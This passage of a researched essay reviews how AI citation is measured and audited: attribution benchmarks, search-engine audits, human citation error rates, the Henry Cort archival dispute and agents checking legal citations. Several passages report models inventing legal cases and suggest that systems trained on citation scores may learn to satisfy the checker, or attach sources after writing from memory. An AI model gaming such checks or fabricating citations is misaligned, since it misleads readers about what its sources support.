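| George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 1, B: 1, C: 0 |
| Harrison died in Los Angeles in November 2001. | D | 0 | D: 0 |
| Harrison's first solo album was called *Wonderwall Music*. | None | 0 | None to score |

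A supplies the birth date and B supplies the album's date, so the first sentence needs both citations. C is irrelevant because it does not support the sentence on its own, and A and B together support it without C. D gives the date of Harrison's death but not the place. The last sentence has no citation, although B would have supported it.

Recall = (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 33 percent

Precision = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50 percent

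All three sentences are true, so the low scores describe only how well a reader could check them from the citations.

Gao and colleagues found that TRUE matched human raters on 85.1 percent of recall judgements and 77.6 percent of precision judgements. Agreement is lower on precision partly because TRUE cannot detect partial support. If one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, ALCE treats the second passage as irrelevant, while the human raters gave it credit.

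A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a passage and citing it, so ALCE scores fluency and correctness as well. On one set of questions, choosing the answer with the highest recall score out of four raised average recall from 75.3 to 83.9 percent as measured by TRUE, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 percent as judged by human raters. A model trained on such a score is therefore likely to improve less than its score does.

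One benchmark result bears on Jing's rule that evidence should come before explanation. When ChatGPT wrote from five supplied passages, its recall on a set of ambiguous factual questions was 73.6 percent. When it answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall fell to 26.7 percent, although the answers were almost as accurate. Many sentences written from memory were correct but did not resemble any passage closely enough for the program to find a match.

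These models date from 2023, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted nine studies that had reused it, and *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports ALCE scores based on TRUE.

### Auditing search engines

The best-known audit of this kind dates from early 2023. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and had 34 people check the answers. Liu and colleagues expected a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic". On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. They suspect that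 some systems copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers with material nobody had asked for.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, ran a similar audit in August 2025, with 303 questions and GPT-5 as the main judge. Between 40 and 68 percent of citations were accurate for three AI search engines, compared with 79.1 percent for GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. In that mode, 12.5 percent of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, compared with 97.5 percent in Perplexity's deep research mode. These products differ so much that an average for "AI citations" would describe hardly any of them. The judge's verdicts correlated imperfectly with those of human annotators (0.62).

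The 2026 audit of Google's summaries is much larger. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery broke the summaries into 98,020 single claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of all the pages that its summary cited. It found 11.0 percent of the claims unsupported:

- For 7.0 percent, no cited page mentioned the claim. One summary told readers that they could buy tickets for the Coachella festival on AXS, a ticket site that none of its sources named.
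- For 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim. One summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around without entering orbit.
- For 1.4 percent, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

The audit itself produced some of these apparent failures. The crawler did not read social media posts, and if every doubtful claim in a summary that cited such a post were supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather pages often changed before the crawler reached them, so a correct forecast could look invented. Lawyers who cite a printed volume do not have this problem, but an auditor of web citations needs a copy of the page as it was when the system used it.

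The 2023 audit's 51.5 percent and the 2026 audit's 89 percent aren't directly comparable, because the audits counted different things. Under the rules of the Google audit, the Harrison answer would score 75 percent. The audit would split the second sentence into a supported claim about the date and an unsupported one about the place, and it would pass the third because B appears elsewhere in the answer. Under *DeepTRACE*'s rules, the answer's citation accuracy would be zero, because the judge considers one source at a time and neither A nor B is enough alone. AI search may well have improved a great deal since 2023, but these audits can't show by how much.

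### From human raters to LLM judges

Between 2021 and 2026, software took over most of the checking from people. The most detailed comparison of the two comes from TREC, an evaluation exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues collected judgements on answers from 45 systems for *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). Full support earned 1 point, partial support half a point, and no support nothing. Human judges and GPT-4o gave the same label in 56 percent of 6,742 cases. On other questions, where the humans saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, agreement was 72 percent, which suggests the label influenced them.

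GPT-4o judged more generously than the humans, choosing "no support" 1,211 times to their 2,338. But the humans were not clearly right. In a study of the disagreements, another person re-judged 537 sampled cases and agreed more with GPT-4o. GPT-4o and the humans also ranked the competing systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79, so an LLM judge can be useful for comparing systems even when its verdict on a particular citation is unreliable. TREC kept its human judges the following year, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

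Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery report much better agreement, with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts matching the human label. But their annotators looked at references the software had already matched to each claim, which is easier than searching every cited page. Judges can also be too strict. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o citations from computer science papers along with the abstracts of the cited works, and it accepted only 16 or 17 percent of the correct citations. With the full text, it accepted 36 to 38 percent.

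### What support scores miss

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a perfect judge of whether a source supports a claim would miss much of what makes a citation good. In one example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, so the citation gets full recall, though a physics book would be a better source.

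Older scores also penalize sentences that need no citation, such as a restatement of the question or a conclusion from the previous sentences. At TREC, any sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. A system that followed Jing's rule and honestly reported NO_EVIDENCE would therefore score zero.

For *CiteEval*, raters set such sentences aside and compared the remaining citations with all ten passages the system had retrieved, including those it had not cited. They then corrected the citations much as a student editor might. They could delete a citation that was misleading, substandard or redundant, or add one that supplied missing evidence, greater precision or a more credible source. Finally, they rated each sentence's original citations from 1 to 5. About 68 percent of their decisions left a citation unchanged. The most common correction, at 11 percent, was to add missing evidence.

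An automatic version built on GPT-4o correlated with these ratings at 0.731, compared with about 0.42 for automatic AIS scores. Some of the difference comes from the stronger model, since an older kind of recall score reached 0.607 with GPT-4o as the judge. The human raters had also followed guidelines based on *CiteEval*'s own principles. Software can therefore apply this broader definition fairly well, but nobody has yet tested whether readers check claims more successfully when systems score well on it.

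### Comparison with the scholarly routines

| Point | Scholarly routines | Attribution measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of citation | A page, or a single reading in a manuscript | A 100-word passage in ALCE; a whole web page in the search audits |
| Degrees of support | Signals that range from direct support to contradiction | Yes or no in AIS; three levels at TREC; a rating from 1 to 5 in *CiteEval* |
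| Contrary sources | *But see*, or a rejected reading in the apparatus | Usually no credit for citing one |
| Quality of the source | An estimate for each statement | Outside AIS; part of the rating in *CiteEval* |
| Dependence between sources | Copies of one account count once | No measure |
| Reason for citing | A signal or note can explain it | Every citation counts as an attempt at support |

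The unit of citation would be easy to improve. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) require a system to name a document and quote the exact words that support each claim, which is stricter than most pinpoint citations. The two fairly small models they tested were generally better at finding the document than the words. On a set of expert questions, one model scored 54 out of 100 for documents and 28 for exact passages, even after a program had corrected its near-quotations.

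Developers could also easily add a check that the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks for research agents test whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the cited web address is real. *DeepTRACE*'s software could not open roughly 15 percent of pages, so the study left them out of the calculations that needed their text, whereas a law review's student editor would have asked the author for a copy.

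Finer scales, as at TREC and in *CiteEval*, capture degrees of support but not what lawyers mean by *cf.* or *but see*. Under AIS, citing *Brown* for a ban on segregated parks fails whether the lawyer wrongly uses no signal or correctly writes *cf.*

ALCE handles *but see* citations even worse. If the readers' letters in the *Der Spiegel* example supported their sentence, ALCE would treat Schuhmann's contrary study as irrelevant and lower the writer's precision score for disclosing it. Developers could fix this by having models label their citations and scoring contrary ones separately. They would also need to search for contrary sources that the answer leaves out. *CiteEval*'s raters already read the uncited passages, so they could look for disagreement there.

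Attribution measures deliberately leave out the quality of the source, and there is a good argument for doing so. If one number covered both quality and support, a system could make up for unsupported claims by citing respectable newspapers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery score the quality of websites separately on a scale from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.000 and Facebook at 0.407. They found that source quality and support for claims were largely independent. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's medical summaries, also treats source quality, grounding and accuracy as separate questions. But a score for a whole website is much cruder than the historian's estimate for each statement.

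Dependence between sources is harder to add, because these measures compare sentences with sources but not sources with each other. The closest attempt is *DeepTRACE*'s "source necessity", the share of listed sources that belong to the smallest set able to support the answer's supported statements. If three websites copy one press release, the measure counts two of them as unnecessary, and a historian would agree. But if three reporters witnessed the same event, it also counts two of them as unnecessary, although their accounts are independent.

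The measures also don't capture why a writer cites something, and none of them shows whether the model used the passage when it wrote the sentence. One possible substitute is to compare a model's choice of source with a human author's. Choi and colleagues use a test in which the right answer is the paper the original author cited. People identified that paper only 69.2 percent of the time, and often more than one paper would have been suitable. A lawyer's citation signal is more informative because it records how the writer meant the source to be read.

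## The case against trusting citations, human or machine

Sceptics doubt that human practice is a good standard for AI citation, although advocates of scholarly routines want AI systems to cite as good scholars do, and language researchers test their measures against human judgement. When researchers open the sources that academic articles cite, they often find that the sources don't support the claims. Readers seldom open the sources, yet they trust a text more when it has citations. Many historians add that judging a source takes experience that can't be reduced to a checklist or score. If the sceptics are right, a model that learned to cite like a scholar would become more persuasive but not much more reliable.

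### How often human citations are wrong

Cumberledge, Smith and Riley (2021), in *Selected Citations from American Historical Review, Economic History Review, Isis*, graded references from five leading history journals by whether the source substantiated the citing statement fully, partially or not at all. From a sample of about 375 references, they estimated a quotation error rate of 24.27 percent. They think the true rate is probably higher, because some citation conventions in history journals make claims hard to check. Their sample also left out references to 100 pages or more of a book, which are among the vaguest. The figure alone isn't enough to tell how they counted partial support, which can greatly change an error rate.

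Citation errors are common in science as well as in history. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) found errors in 25 percent of 250 randomly chosen citations.

Medicine has the most evidence on citation errors. *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, by Baethge and Jergas, combines 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimates that 16.9 percent were wrong. About half of these were major errors, in which the source did not agree with the claim at all. The rate had not improved over the past decade, so the drop from 25.4 percent in the pair's earlier review probably reflects a different set of studies rather than more careful authors.

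In most of this research, outsiders judge whether a citation is fair. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, asked the cited authors instead. They collected citations from the journals of five open-access publishers and showed 2,648 researchers a citation of their own work, along with the paragraph it appeared in. The survey's headline error rate is 16.6 percent, which is the share of researchers who disagreed that the citation was appropriate. Other answers in the survey give very different rates.

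| What counts as an error | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| The cited article contradicts the statement or has nothing to do with it | 8.1% |
| The cited author considers the citation misleading | 12.7% |
| The cited author does not consider the citation appropriate | 16.6% |
| The cited article gives anything less than full support | 37.6% |

The human error rate therefore depends on how error is defined. The AIS test, which fails a sentence for one unsupported detail, is closest to the bottom row. The surveyed authors were often less strict. Of those who thought a citation oversimplified their work, 43.7 percent still called it appropriate. Only about 2 percent of the 127,928 invited authors replied, so their views may not be representative. Wakeling and colleagues suspect that email filters blocked many invitations.

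These error rates are a problem for developers who hope to use scholars' citations as clean training labels. They are weaker evidence against cite-checking, because none of them come from law reviews, where students open every source before publication. In The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*, Cumberledge blames most errors on "simple negligence", such as taking the wrong number from a table or copying a claim and its reference from another article without reading the reference. Cumberledge and his co-authors think journals could reduce errors by verifying references, but consider this an unrealistic burden on editors. Their objection is to the amount of work, which software might reduce if it can judge well enough whether a source supports a claim. A study of quotation errors in law reviews would show how much cite-checking achieves.

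In the 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, about a quarter of AI search engines' citations failed to support their sentences, which is close to the rate for history journals. But the search engines mostly reported simple facts from web pages, while historians summarize arguments and archives, so the similar rates don't show that the search engines cited as well as historians. A fair comparison would have the same raters grade both kinds of text under the same definition of support.

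Citators, the tools lawyers use to check whether a case is still good law, make mistakes too. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had reported that the later case treated the earlier one negatively. He read the opinions to see which citators were right. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and a newer service, BCite, missed or mislabelled more than two-thirds. Kristina Niedringhaus, reviewing the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that all three citators agreed there was negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 pairs. Each citator mislabelled at least one of the four cases in the sample that the Supreme Court had overruled, and one mislabelled three.

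Hellyer's method could not reveal cases that all three services had missed, so the real failure rate may be higher. A developer who penalized a model for relying on overruled cases would sometimes use a wrong label. But disagreement between citators is useful because it shows a lawyer or auditor which cases to read.

### How errors spread

In 1980 two researchers published a short letter about opioid use among hospital patients. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than a fifth of them mentioned the hospital setting. Writers used the letter as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general, and the belief that addiction was rare contributed to the later opioid epidemic.

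Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, begin with this letter, then look for similar distortion across academic publishing. Their software picks out sentences that report a finding and end with a single citation. It then searches the cited paper for sentences that state results or conclusions, and a trained model scores how closely each one matches the citing sentence, from 1 for a completely different claim to 5 for an identical one. Each citing sentence keeps its highest score. Across roughly 13 million pairs of sentences, most scores were around 3.5. Authors reported findings more accurately when the cited paper was recent, close to their own field and free to read.

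Chen and colleagues also found what they call a "telephone effect", after the children's game. Suppose paper A reports a result for hospital patients, and paper B cites it without mentioning the hospital. If paper C cites both, it is more likely to stray from what paper A reported than if paper B had described the result accurately. So citing the original doesn't prove that a writer took the claim from it.

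The scores are a rough measure of how much information two sentences share, and a low score can mean that the software compared the wrong sentences. In one published example, the citing sentence is about why brain scans vary within one person, while the matched sentence is about differences between scanners. The cited paper may well discuss variation within a person elsewhere. Such mismatches make the average score hard to interpret, but they distort comparisons between groups of papers less if they affect each group about equally.

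Older research detected copying among authors as a textual editor would, by looking for shared mistakes. *Theory of citing* (2011) describes a well-known book that got the title of one of its references wrong. Of 148 papers that cited both the book and the misnamed work, 34 repeated the mistake. In another case, seven papers quoted a passage by the philosopher Ortega that an earlier study had distorted, and six of them reproduced every distortion. The second case is stronger evidence because somebody may read a work and still copy its title from another bibliography, but a writer with the original passage open would probably not reproduce another author's misquotation.

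Historical myths spread in the same way. Hundreds of writers have repeated the story that Napoleon's offer of a 12,000-franc prize led Nicolas Appert to invent canned food. In his newsletter Age of Invention, the historian Anton Howes traces the story to an 1869 mistranslation of a vague French source, and finds that the government rewarded Appert more than a decade after the invention. Tracing an anecdote to its origin takes a long time, and few authors do it.

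### The dispute over Henry Cort

In 1783 the English ironmaster Henry Cort patented a method of making bar iron by heating bundles of scrap iron and passing them through grooved rollers. In July 2023 Jenny Bulstrode, a historian at University College London, argued in the journal *History and Technology* that Cort had taken the process from 76 Black metalworkers at John Reeder's foundry in Jamaica. The article had passed peer review and had more than 200 footnotes. Newspapers and broadcasters in several countries reported its claim.

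Oliver Jelf, then a master's student, went to the main archival sources that Bulstrode cited and transcribed them for others to read. In *The origin of Henry Cort's iron-rolling process* (2025), he compares the sources with the article's claims. The journal's editors had rejected his criticisms in a long published defence of the article. The table shows four of the main disagreements.

| Claim | What Jelf found in the cited sources | The editors' answer |
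|---|---|---|
| The foundry used grooved rollers on iron | A memorandum by Reeder's daughter that mentions neither grooved rollers nor a rolling mill | No source mentions them directly, but the workers made grooved rollers for sugar mills, so the inference is sound |
| Cort's relative John Cort landed in Portsmouth on the *Abby* and told him about the foundry | A letter about a different ship, the *Princess Royal*, reaching Portsmouth, and a newspaper notice of the *Abby*'s arrival in Lancaster | The journal has corrected the ship's name, and the navy still connected Jamaica with Portsmouth |
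| Ships carried the foundry's remains towards Portsmouth | A letter reporting that "such of the stock as might be of use to the enemy" went onto navy ships, with no destination | The stock included sugar-mill equipment, and Cort patented a practice, not a machine |
| The governor had the foundry destroyed partly for fear of Black retribution | A plan for defending the mountains against a French and Spanish invasion | The plan drew on earlier wars with the Maroons, communities founded by people who had escaped slavery |

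Jelf is right that the cited sources do not directly support the claims about the rollers and the ship. The editors concede the point about the rollers, and the journal published a correction about the ship. Bulstrode had written, without qualification, "they had grooved rollers". A lawyer making the same argument would have needed *see* or *cf.* before the citation, and a parenthetical to explain the inference from sugar to iron. Readers could then have judged the inference for themselves.

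The editors also argue more broadly that historians have to read these archives "against the grain", because the slaveholders and colonial officials who created them had little reason to record inventions by the people they enslaved. Their argument is a good explanation of why direct evidence might be missing, but it does not supply any. Jelf adds that Reeder was in debt after the foundry's destruction and patented another invention in 1786, yet never mentioned a new way of working iron. Jelf's first paper dismisses the accusation against Cort as "baseless". A follow-up, *Henry Cort and the 'Black metallurgists'*, concludes more cautiously that Bulstrode's account "remains unproven", which fits the evidence better.

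A reader would have had trouble judging this dispute by counting endorsements, because some of them shared a source. In its *BSHS council statement on black metallurgists*, the British Society for the History of Science supported Bulstrode, condemned the abuse she had received, and cited the editors' review as confirmation of her accuracy. By the historian's rule about independence, the society and the editors count as one witness on that point. Several of Bulstrode's critics relied on Jelf's transcriptions. In *Dr Bulstrode on Black Metallurgists and the Industrial Revolution*, written for a group that campaigns against what it considers ideological history, Goldman objects that the editors were judging their own decision to publish. The editors say the publisher oversaw the review. Goldman also reports that the editors declined to print Jelf's paper, which came out in Historical Metallurgy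 (2025) two years after the original article.

Howes concludes from cases like this that "hardly anyone ever bothers to check". Peer reviewers can't help much because they rarely have the documents. *History's Replication Crisis* (2023), a blog post by an economist who often reviews historians' work, explains that a referee can't travel to an archive for each new source and has to trust the author to report it honestly.

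Footnotes exposed the error here, although they did not prevent it. Defenders of scholarly citation can point out that Bulstrode's references were precise enough for a student to find the documents, and that Jelf's transcriptions were public within about two months. The editors also note that the footnote about the ship let any reader check the interpretation.

A vague footnote can leave readers unable to check a claim. *History's Footnote Problem* describes a historian who read an article about letters that a clergyman had supposedly exchanged with American officials in 1916 and 1920, although the clergyman had died in 1913. The footnotes gave only "RG 84", an enormous group of records in the US national archives, and a volume number. The article's author did not answer an email, so the historian went to the archives and leafed through thousands of documents. He found no trace of the clergyman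 and still could not say whether the letters existed.

Howes suggests that journals should require historians to deposit photographs or transcriptions of any archival source that readers can't find online. An AI system that writes from digital documents could do this much more easily by storing a copy of every passage it cites.

### Readers who don't look

A citation can expose an error only if somebody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect readers' trust. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people got answers without citations, and others got answers with one or five. For some of the people who got citations, the software replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

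People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though less than when the links were relevant. Five citations didn't increase trust more than one did. The software found the relevant links by running a Google search on the finished answer, so they weren't the chatbot's sources either.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.77 percent. Holding the mouse over a number to see the web address counted as a check, so participants may have read the sources even less often. Those who checked gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people monitor what they distrust, but some participants may have lost trust because of what they saw. This is a single experiment from March 2024, and its participants had nothing at stake, unlike a lawyer whose opponent will look for mistakes.

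Low checking rates matter less for published scholarship, because one careful reader can correct a text for everyone else, but such corrections are rare. Wakeling and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the researchers they surveyed had ever taken action over a bad citation of their work, about a fifth of those who had come across one. One respondent wrote, "Life's too short to get that worried about it".

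AI answers lose most of the protection that comes from having many readers. Bulstrode's article had more than 22,000 views when Howes wrote about it, and only one reader needed to go to the archives. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who probably won't open the links. A system that relies on readers to catch errors therefore needs somebody to collect and check a sample of its answers.

### Judgement that rules may not capture

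Some historians would object even if every citation were accurate. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi examine chatbots that answer questions from the archives of the European Parliament and the collections of Luxembourg's national library, with references to the documents. They cite a report that the Parliament's assistant bases each answer on at most ten documents, and that it draws these from 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million. If all ten references were correct, the user would still not know what the other files contain, or what the institution never kept or digitized.

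In Finn and Khosrowi's account, a historian searches widely, selects sources by stated criteria, criticizes them, puts them in context and compares the result with other historians' work. The assistants skip or skim these steps. Their promoters obscure the difference with slogans about archives that "speak directly to citizens", and one LinkedIn user praised the Parliament's assistant for offering history that "is not filtered, not opinionated". Finn and Khosrowi's evidence for how the public understands these tools is mostly such comments and press coverage, so it cannot show how common the misunderstanding is. They accept that the assistants are useful for finding documents, but would like archives to call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an answer and to tell users how many documents it draws on.

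HistoRAG partly addresses this objection by having the historian choose the sources before a model interprets them. A developer can also instruct a model to apply Langlois and Seignobos's questions to each statement. Answering them is harder, because the answers often depend on knowledge from outside the source, as with *Rationalisierung* in the letters to *Der Spiegel*.

The Cort dispute shows how hard it would be to train a model on expert judgement. In the passage about defending Jamaica, the governor wrote that an army in the mountains "would become formidable". Bulstrode took this as evidence that the governor feared armed Black resistance on the island. Jelf took the army to be the island's British defenders, which is the natural reading of the surrounding paragraphs. The journal's editors, both professional historians, called Bulstrode's reading accurate because of the earlier Maroon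 wars. A developer who needed one correct label for this passage would have to overrule someone with relevant training. Recording both readings and the reasons for them in an apparatus would be more honest but much less convenient to use as a score.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views can accept these error rates. They disagree about what would have to be true before anyone relied on an AI system's citations.

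- **Can software tell whether a cited page supports a claim?** Attribution measures depend on it. Supporters of scholarly routines need it too, if they want checking on the scale of a law review without its staff. Sceptics expect software to do worst on the overstatements and missing context that human authors also get wrong.
- **Does a citation show which source the model used?** A historian who adds notes afterwards, as Ranke did, may not mind. Sceptics mind a great deal, because a system could write from memory and then attach respectable sources.
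- **Can models judge whether sources are independent and still authoritative?** Advocates of source criticism consider this essential. AIS deliberately leaves it out. Sceptics expect models to treat repetition as proof.
- **Can developers train models on citation checks?** Researchers who build the measures hope that higher scores will mean better-supported text. Sceptics expect models to learn what satisfies the checker.
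- **Who will check the answers that readers don't?** Scholarly routines assume a patient reader with access to the sources, and automatic measures assume a judge that is right often enough. A sceptic would want evidence of both before counting a citation in a text's favour.

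## Can software tell whether a cited page supports a claim?

Software can look up a cited case in a database and compare a quotation with the original, character by character. Deciding whether the cited page supports the claim takes judgement, so developers use a language model for this, and the results are much less reliable.

Two numbers describe how well a checker works. Its recall is the share of bad citations that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good citations that it flags by mistake. (In ALCE, "citation recall" is a grade for the writer of an answer, not for a checker.) Readers need both numbers to judge a checker, because one that flags every citation has perfect recall but is useless.

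### Finding the source

Language models still invent legal cases. *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25 percent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models led to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1. GPT-4o also cited more obscure cases than GPT-3.5, which makes its citations harder to verify.

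The Princeton researchers then built a benchmark for programs that look for such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of cases written by language models, only 42 of which were correct. The programs were agents, which are language models that can search and read over many steps. Each could use the web and CourtListener, the Free Law Project's public database of decisions, and most had a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows the percentage of errors that three agents found in the 390 test excerpts. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent, and here it ran the model Opus 4.8.

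| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citation leads to no case | 100 | 100 | 93.5 |
| The case name and the citation do not match | 100 | 100 | 83.8 |
| A quotation has altered words | 95.2 | 78.6 | 71.7 |
| The sentence misstates the case | 83.2 | 60.3 | 66.4 |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8 | 18.9 | 3.6 |

The first row slightly overstates how well the agents catch fake citations, because the researchers made the fakes by inventing series of law reports, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A more convincing fake would name a real series and a plausible page. That citation would usually lead to a different case, and the agents caught most of those mismatches too.

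Real cases that are missing from the database cause more trouble. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, many of them because they used a commercial database's numbering. A program that relied on the lookup alone would call all 132 fake. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of them, GPT-5 25.0 percent and Claude Code 10.9 percent. The better agents kept searching after the lookup failed. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, for example, GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number. This is reasonable evidence but weaker than the decision itself, because one filing could copy a fake case from another, and the researchers counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

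Missing data also explains some of the poor results for page numbers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9 percent had no usable text or no page numbers, a problem that a law student with a Westlaw subscription would not have.

GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of its flags were correct. Claude Code found fewer errors, 62.8 percent, but 76.1 percent of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were bad, far more than in a carefully edited brief, so both agents would produce a larger share of false alarms in ordinary use. Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers. The researchers corrected 17 slips in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

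### Matching the quoted words

The Princeton researchers planted misquotations by replacing one or two words with near-synonyms. In one brief, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". An ordinary program that compares characters would catch every such change if it had the full text of the decision. Claude Code missed more than a quarter of them. A developer who has the text should therefore use an ordinary program to check quotations.

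Strict matching can flag genuine quotations as false. Scanning software misreads letters, lawyers mark small changes with brackets, and one source prints "fact checking" where another has "factchecking". Language models also often reproduce a passage with a few words wrong. Yeginbergen and colleagues replaced each near-quotation with the closest passage in the cited document if the two were similar enough. They measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both versions by the number that appear in either, and set the threshold at 0.7.

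With such a threshold, a matcher that accepts a harmless slip in a ten-word phrase will also accept "reversed" in place of "affirmed". The planted misquotation fails only narrowly. The original phrase, "the parties' dispute over arbitrability specifically falls within those carve-outs", has ten different words. The altered version keeps eight of them and adds two, so the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If only one word had changed, the similarity would be 9/11, or 0.82, and the misquotation would pass.

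The repair helped a great deal in some tests. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the small open model Qwen3-8B's score for citing the right passage rose from 12.8 to 61.9 out of 100. But on biomedical questions, the score of another small model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 28.8 to 20.9.

Yeginbergen and colleagues also tried to prevent misquotation altogether. While the model was writing a quotation, their software let it choose only words that continued a passage in the source, so every finished quotation was exact. But an exact quotation can still be irrelevant, and Qwen3-8B scored only 55, 17 and 27 for choosing the right passage on the three sets of questions.

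### Judging support

Sellers of legal software have sometimes blurred these distinctions. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. Depending on the tool, 17 to 33 percent of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. These figures include wrong answers as well as citation errors, and they describe products that are now more than two years old.

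One of the failures shows why it isn't enough to check that a source exists and contains the quoted words. A Westlaw tool reported that a court had recognized "participants' full intellectual property protection" for things they created in the online game Second Life. The case is real and the decision contains those words, but the judge was describing the game maker's announcement, not the court's ruling. To catch this error, a person or program has to understand whose position the judge was describing.

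The most direct test of such judgement is *Is this Citation on Point?*, which starts with real citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs and corrupts them in three ways:

- It replaces the cited case with an unrelated one.
- It replaces the case with another that the same opinion cites nearby.
- It keeps the case and changes only the page.

The model receives the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page. If the citation gives no page, the model receives the whole decision instead. It must answer yes or no and give a reason. Since the software supplies the text, gaps in a database cannot affect the result.

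Models caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74 to 93 percent of the cases taken from nearby. They did far worse when only the page was wrong, as the table shows. All figures are percentages. "High reasoning" is a setting that makes the model reason at length before answering.

| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: false alarms |
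|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5 | 43.7 | 71.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 51.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.0 | 20.0 | 59.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.6 | 9.8 | 59.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 68.6 | 28.5 |
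| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 11.9 | 74.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.3 | 11.9 | 82.7 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

The results differ partly because some models flag citations more readily than others. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also rejected more than a third of the good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected very few good citations but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. High reasoning made GPT-5.4 more accurate, since it caught more of the wrong pages and rejected slightly fewer good citations. The table covers 2026's earlier models, and AI companies have since released stronger ones, so it doesn't show the limit of what software can do.

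The figures for briefs are less certain, because the briefs contained only 145 citations with a page number to alter. Some labels may also be wrong, because a changed page can support the claim by chance, in which case the model is right to accept it. Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with the experiment's labels 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs. One analyst agreed only 70 percent of the time on briefs. The analysts could also read the whole decision, while the models saw only the page. Still, if one in eight of the wrong-page labels were mistaken, a perfect checker would score about 88 percent, so mislabelling on that scale can't explain scores below 61.

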